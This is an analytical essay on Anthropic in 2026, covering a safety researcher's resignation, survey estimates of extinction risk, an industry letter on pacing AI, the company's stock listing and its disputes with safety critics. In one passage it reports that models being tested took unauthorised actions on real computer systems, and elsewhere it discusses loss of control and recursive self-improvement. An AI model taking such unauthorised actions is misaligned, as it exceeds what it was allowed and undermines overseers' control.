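Marks's claim about seniority is the hardest to check. If it is true, the fear extends beyond junior staff who know little about the company's plans. A sceptic would answer that senior staff also gain the most when the product looks powerful. Axios quotes Marks with the qualifier "in general", which Nolan left out.

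Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account “broadly accurate”. The three statements are good evidence of what some of Anthropic's safety staff believe, but much weaker evidence that the risk exceeds 10%, since Hubinger offered that number as a personal judgement. Newton (2026), crediting the Washington Post, noted in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had posted similar warnings for years. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that an AI system that thought it could kill people would do so. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the sense of doom there more often attracts talented people and gives them a purpose than drives them away. Saying these things in public therefore probably takes less courage there than it would elsewhere.

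### The 2022 survey

Nolan compared Hubinger's estimate with results from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers. She wrote that the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about humanity losing control of advanced AI. She called the 10% figure close to Hubinger's.

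Both medians match the survey's results, but the comparison with Hubinger's estimate is misleading. The survey questions set no deadline, and a 10% chance at any time in the future is a far milder forecast than his, which was more than 10% by 2036. The survey also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power over events, whereas Hubinger was writing about everyone dying.

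The word "rising" is also a problem. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster caused that way cannot be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups of respondents, so nobody had to give consistent answers. The gap between the groups' answers may be noise, or people may find a disaster more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

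Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger edition in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, and found the same two medians. They also asked a third group about the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. By that measure, Hubinger was much more worried than a typical researcher in the field. Nolan's broader point, that the concern was not new, is still correct. Both editions are too old to show how researchers' views had changed by the summer of 2026.

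### The July letter and the companies' plans

That summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Nolan wrote that more than 1,300 employees across the leading labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Lichtenberg put the number of signatories at more than 1,100, and The Straits Times at more than 1,000. The letter may have gained signatures between counts.

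Both of those reports say that the signatories were asking for the US government's help, which Nolan left out. They also quote the letter as being about "pacing" development, a vaguer word than slowing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, so it is poor evidence of a revolt by staff against their bosses. It fits the race argument better, because people who ran these companies were asking for outside help to do what they found hard to do alone.

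Nolan wrote that, partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. Huamani described a narrower pause, in which both companies stopped some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. The difference matters because a company can stop risky tests and keep building its next model. OpenAI's new training run in late August shows that any pause in its training was either partial or short.

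Nolan wrote that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but its listing had slipped towards the following year. In her view, both companies were struggling to balance safety research and their public messages about safety against the need to win over developers before going public. Anthropic listed on 19 November at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

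Nolan did include the companies' main defence. Their executives said safety and capability need not conflict, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They hoped such models would work out how to make later ones safe, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned in 2023. Nolan signalled her doubt by writing that they had “tried to claim” this. Her doubt is sound, because the consequences can be worse when a more powerful model does go against its users' intentions. Her article has no comment from either company on Coxon's resignation and does not mention a request for one.

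### Mrinank Sharma's exit

Nolan wrote that Anthropic had “largely avoided these rebukes”, with most of the public criticism aimed at OpenAI. The comparison is fair, given how many people left OpenAI in 2024, but her article does not mention that Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team only seven months before Coxon.

Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) covered Sharma's departure on 11 February. He said the safety team constantly faced “pressures to set aside what matters most”. His concerns included bioterrorism, and AI was only part of the peril he had in mind. According to Newton, he was distressed about the pace of progress and Anthropic's part in it, and left to pursue a poetry degree.

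Sharma's complaint about safety culture is in one respect more serious than Coxon's. Sharma worked on safety and said the pressure already existed inside the company, whereas Coxon expected corner-cutting in the future. But in the remarks Semafor quoted, Sharma did not identify a decision that the pressure had changed, so it is hard to know how much harm it did. Nolan's "largely" is still defensible if his exit is included, but naming him would have given her readers a better sense of Anthropic's record.

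### Reach and credibility

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Sharma's resignation post had reached roughly 1 million in two days, and Leike's 2024 post about OpenAI's priorities drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg, a colleague of Nolan's at Fortune, collected these figures and asked why this warning had spread when earlier ones, some from more senior people, had not. He thought the main reason was timing. Americans had turned against new data centres in the first months of 2026, so by September the public already distrusted AI companies.

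He also suggested an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma. Still, the political response was unusually broad. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk “scary as hell”, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

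Critics suspected hype, and Axios summarised their charge that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon had anticipated this in his post, writing that it was “not a marketing stunt”. He then told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI through shares he owned, but he had attacked the company in the same post.

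Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic, so Coxon's answer about his shares does not cover them. Even so, it would be strange marketing to tell investors, weeks before a planned listing, that the company has no plan for its most important technical problem. Axios's own writers made the better criticism that warnings this vague are “impossible to validate or appraise”. Nobody outside the labs could check what Coxon said about private fears, and he had not described a specific decision for outsiders to investigate.

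### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about Coxon. Newton reported that Anthropic said on 9 September that it had hired METR, an AI research organisation, to investigate its models' unauthorised actions. Three days later, Amodei published an essay on his website.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast", which suggests he was not calling for a halt. One of his two reasons for slowing down was how quickly AI had been advancing since about that summer.

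Amodei had been moving toward this position for a while, although the timing makes his essay look like a reply to Coxon. He wrote that he had become convinced “over the last few months”. At Davos early in the year, he said that AI was progressing too fast and that regulation should force the leading companies to slow down, according to Semafor's February report. In June, one of Anthropic's cofounders wrote that the world would benefit from having “the option to slow or temporarily pause” work on the most advanced models, Semafor reported. In September, Amodei went further and said that companies had to use that option. Coxon's post may have affected when he said so, but it is unlikely to have changed his mind.

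Amodei accepted part of Coxon's case, writing that building AI too fast is “reckless” and that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he kept the argument Coxon had rejected, that if careful companies do not build the technology, people lose its benefits or it ends up “in the hands of authoritarian powers”. Anthropic's answer had been a “race to the top”, in which it would succeed commercially while building carefully, and so make companies compete on safety. Coxon thought the pressure to compete would eventually make even a careful company skip steps.

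They disagree mainly about whether Anthropic can slow down while its rivals carry on. Sam Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Straits Times, so there was some chance that the labs would slow down together. Two months after his first essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

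## Anthropic's dispute with AI safety advocates, November 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation gave the public one employee's view of Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a feature published on 28 November, nine days after the company's shares began trading, covers the culture of the whole company. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew, and that some prominent people in AI safety, a field once sympathetic to the company, now saw it as a threat.

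Nolan's account of the culture comes from three former employees and two people familiar with the company, whom she did not name. She also quoted Steven Adler on the lost allies. Adler left OpenAI and later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

Nolan had written about the subject in September, when Anthropic was heading for a $2 trillion listing. Fortune lists her September 17 newsletter under a headline that includes the words “some of the loudest critics are company insiders”. Coxon had attacked the company the week before, and two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, had backed his warnings about the technology. “Critics” is a little strong for Hubinger, if the headline refers to him, because he had also defended the company.

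### The split from OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with a technology as powerful as AI. Some said that personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also contributed.

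Other reporting supports this mixture of motives but puts Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, at the centre of the personal quarrel. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an account by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer. She found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also slights, power struggles and a constant feeling of being overlooked, especially between Dario Amodei and Brockman. According to a Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, Brockman was a friend of Daniela's from the payments company Stripe and often visited the group house where the siblings lived. He had tried and failed to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team in 2015.

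Anthropic's former allies now disagree with the company about what a trustworthy lab would do differently, a question that arguing about whom to trust doesn't settle.

### Effective altruism among the early staff

Holden Karnofsky, then Daniela Amodei's fiancé, lived in the same house. He had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement concerned with giving whose members compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do. Preventing a disaster that could kill everyone ranks very high by that measure if few people are working on it. This reasoning led the movement to rank AI among the most neglected risks and made some of its members want jobs at AI companies.

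Nolan wrote that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from effective altruism. They brought that movement's habits of giving with them. Dario Amodei, his cofounder Jack Clark and the researcher Amanda Askell have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and told him that all the cofounders had done so. He wrote from memory and gave only the gist of conversations.

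The listing made those promises worth a great deal. A Fortune headline of 23 November put the founders' giving pledge at $112 billion and called it “voluntary, revocable”. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, dislikes the prospect of effective altruists having so much money, and thinks the movement is gaining power through Anthropic. This is compatible with Nolan's account, because new hires can dilute the movement inside the company while its older members' shares buy it more influence outside. Safety organisations may hope for some of that money, which gives them a reason not to criticise Anthropic in public.

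### Growth and the stock market listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its Nasdaq listing and another $26 billion through a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Nolan put the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by the time of her article. At the listing ceremony, Dario Amodei said that “an obsession with safety and public benefit” had been part of the company from the start. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”.

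Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Nolan reported that some people were nonetheless asking whether its culture could survive in a public company, and whether it had already betrayed its founding principles.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had more than 5,000 staff. Her Fortune colleagues had published much lower figures. Fore (2026) gave more than 2,500 on 25 August, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, gave 3,500 in October. Either Anthropic's staff doubled in three months or the earlier figures were already out of date when published. If it did double, about half the staff had worked there for less time than Coxon had when he resigned.

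Growth like this could weaken a safety culture even if nobody intended it. The first recruits joined a small research group because they were afraid of AI, whereas someone who joined in 2026 could have come for the shares. Fore reported in August that Anthropic's leaders were worried about staff putting money before the mission, and that the company had reportedly begun to raise the subject in its culture interviews with job candidates. This supports Nolan's unnamed sources, since Anthropic's leaders had good reason to play the problem down. But it is evidence of concern about the culture and an attempt to protect it, more than of a change in how the company handles risk.

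There is also evidence that the old culture was still strong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that he leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, jokingly nicknamed “Dario Vision Quests”. The journalist Rowland Manthorpe thinks the company's dire warnings are sincere, and says they come from the top and people repeat them throughout the organisation. In *Notes on Anthropic*, he recalls that one researcher mentioned a hopeful view of AI's effect on the quality of advice only after their interview had ended.

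People from the AI safety field were also still joining Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, in the autumn of 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). His move is only one example, and it came a year before the listing.

None of this rules out what Nolan's sources told her, since staff can talk about extinction constantly and still lose arguments about a launch date. As with Coxon's charges, only evidence about particular decisions would settle the matter, such as a release that went ahead over an objection.

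Readers can't tell from the descriptions "former employee" and "familiar with the company" when a person left, whether they worked on safety, or whether they still own shares. Someone who left in 2023 would have seen the company grow only from a start-up into a slightly larger one. "At times" is also hard to check without dates.

Nolan's sources may have had good reasons to stay anonymous. Vendrov shared his recollections under his own name, but he chose them partly to avoid breaching the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. He also warned that he had held a junior role for a short time and had very little idea what was happening at Anthropic now. A named source can therefore be easier to assess but still unable to discuss the most important decisions.

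### The break with former allies

Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was “absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community”, and that many researchers he knew believed it was “the most likely company to get everyone killed”. A researcher could believe this while thinking Anthropic more careful than every rival, because the company most likely to cause a catastrophe may be the one most likely to build superintelligence first.

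A group of critics had published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before the listing. They wrote that Anthropic warns about the dangers of recursively self-improving AI “yet races to build it first”. They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it “quietly weakened its safety pledges” and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement, and called the signatories a rare coalition.

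The coalition's breadth makes it harder to treat as the safety community's verdict. Several signatories work on AI risk, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Others are eminent in different fields, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Guillaume Verdon, who signed with his pseudonym Beff Jezos, is known for wanting AI to advance faster. Igor Babuschkin cofounded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who co-writes the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, was advising xAI in 2025. A few of these names are enough to support Nolan's claim that some prominent former sympathisers have broken with Anthropic, but the full list is weaker evidence of how many safety researchers agree with them.

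The complaint about lobbying stems from a dispute over a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked to the press in October. Zvi Mowshowitz thought parts of the draft were stronger than a rival proposal and parts were weaker. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Some ideas, he said, including those in Amodei's September call for a slowdown, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered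 that Congress learns from a draft bill what a company will settle for, so a weak one is a bad sign even if the company would like more.

Anthropic also faced the opposite complaint, that its proposals would give the leading labs too much control. In another newsletter of 17 September, *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, Nolan (2026) reported the Canadian AI company Cohere's warning that safety rules built around a few dominant companies could become “a cartel by any other name”. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Nolan that she supported regulation but did not want a small set of labs to both build the technology and set the rules.

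Soares published his own criticism on the day of the listing, under the username So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He admits he is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who accepts that reasoning has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to justify it. This is a better test of Anthropic than whether it is safer than OpenAI, because it allows for competitive pressure and judges the company by what it is doing to reduce that pressure. Soares thinks Anthropic is failing. He points to a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic,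 a claim Coxon disavowed almost immediately.

### The protest of 19 November

Nolan reported that Coxon was among more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, and her article includes a photograph of him addressing them. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of the group Stop AI. A police lieutenant said the four would each get a ticket and a court date. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that protesters also gathered in New York.

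The demand was timely because Anthropic had recently amended its prospectus to warn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* two weeks before the listing. It is less clear what a ban would cover, because Pho's definition of recursive self-improvement is wider than Nolan's. It includes systems that merely refine themselves, so a ban based on it could cover much more ordinary work.

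Nolan wrote that the divisions between Anthropic and its old allies were “on full display” that day. Coxon's presence supports her claim, since he had chosen to work at the company, but Stop AI's does not, because its name suggests it was never likely to be an ally of a company that builds AI.

### Anthropic's “race to the top”

An Anthropic spokesperson answered Nolan with the company's “race to the top” argument that a lab can build AI carefully, succeed commercially and get its rivals to compete on safety. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI systems that “put safety and humans at the center” while maximising the benefits for humanity.

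The idea reverses the race argument. If customers and talented researchers prefer the safer company, rivals have to become safer to win them back. Amodei applies this to hiring. Fore (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, that he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic. After five such conversations, Amodei said, “the other company gets really sick of it”.

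Anthropic's listing is good evidence that a company can talk about catastrophe and still make a fortune. It is harder to show that rivals will copy its precautions, but there is at least one example. In September Amodei called on AI companies to admit independent evaluators, and within days Altman said OpenAI would have them inside the company too. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI had announced by early December that it was allowing them in some form.

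Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used similar reasoning to conclude that new rules are unnecessary. Nolan's September newsletter on regulation reported his view that careless companies will lose customers because people will avoid AI agents they can't trust. Amodei, by contrast, wants legislation, which suggests that he doesn't expect competition over safety to be enough. Customers can stop using an unreliable product, but they can't do much about a risk that appears only in an unreleased system.

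Anthropic then took a step that partly meets Soares's test. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, and asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported this on 1 December and added that OpenAI and Britain's prime minister had followed. The proposal would only delay the process that the protesters wanted to ban.

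Whether a delay is enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks the company's position looks good if its methods can solve the problems and grim if the problems are well beyond those methods. Three months of extra testing could be valuable in the first case, but in the second the labs would resume with a more capable model and the same unsolved problem.
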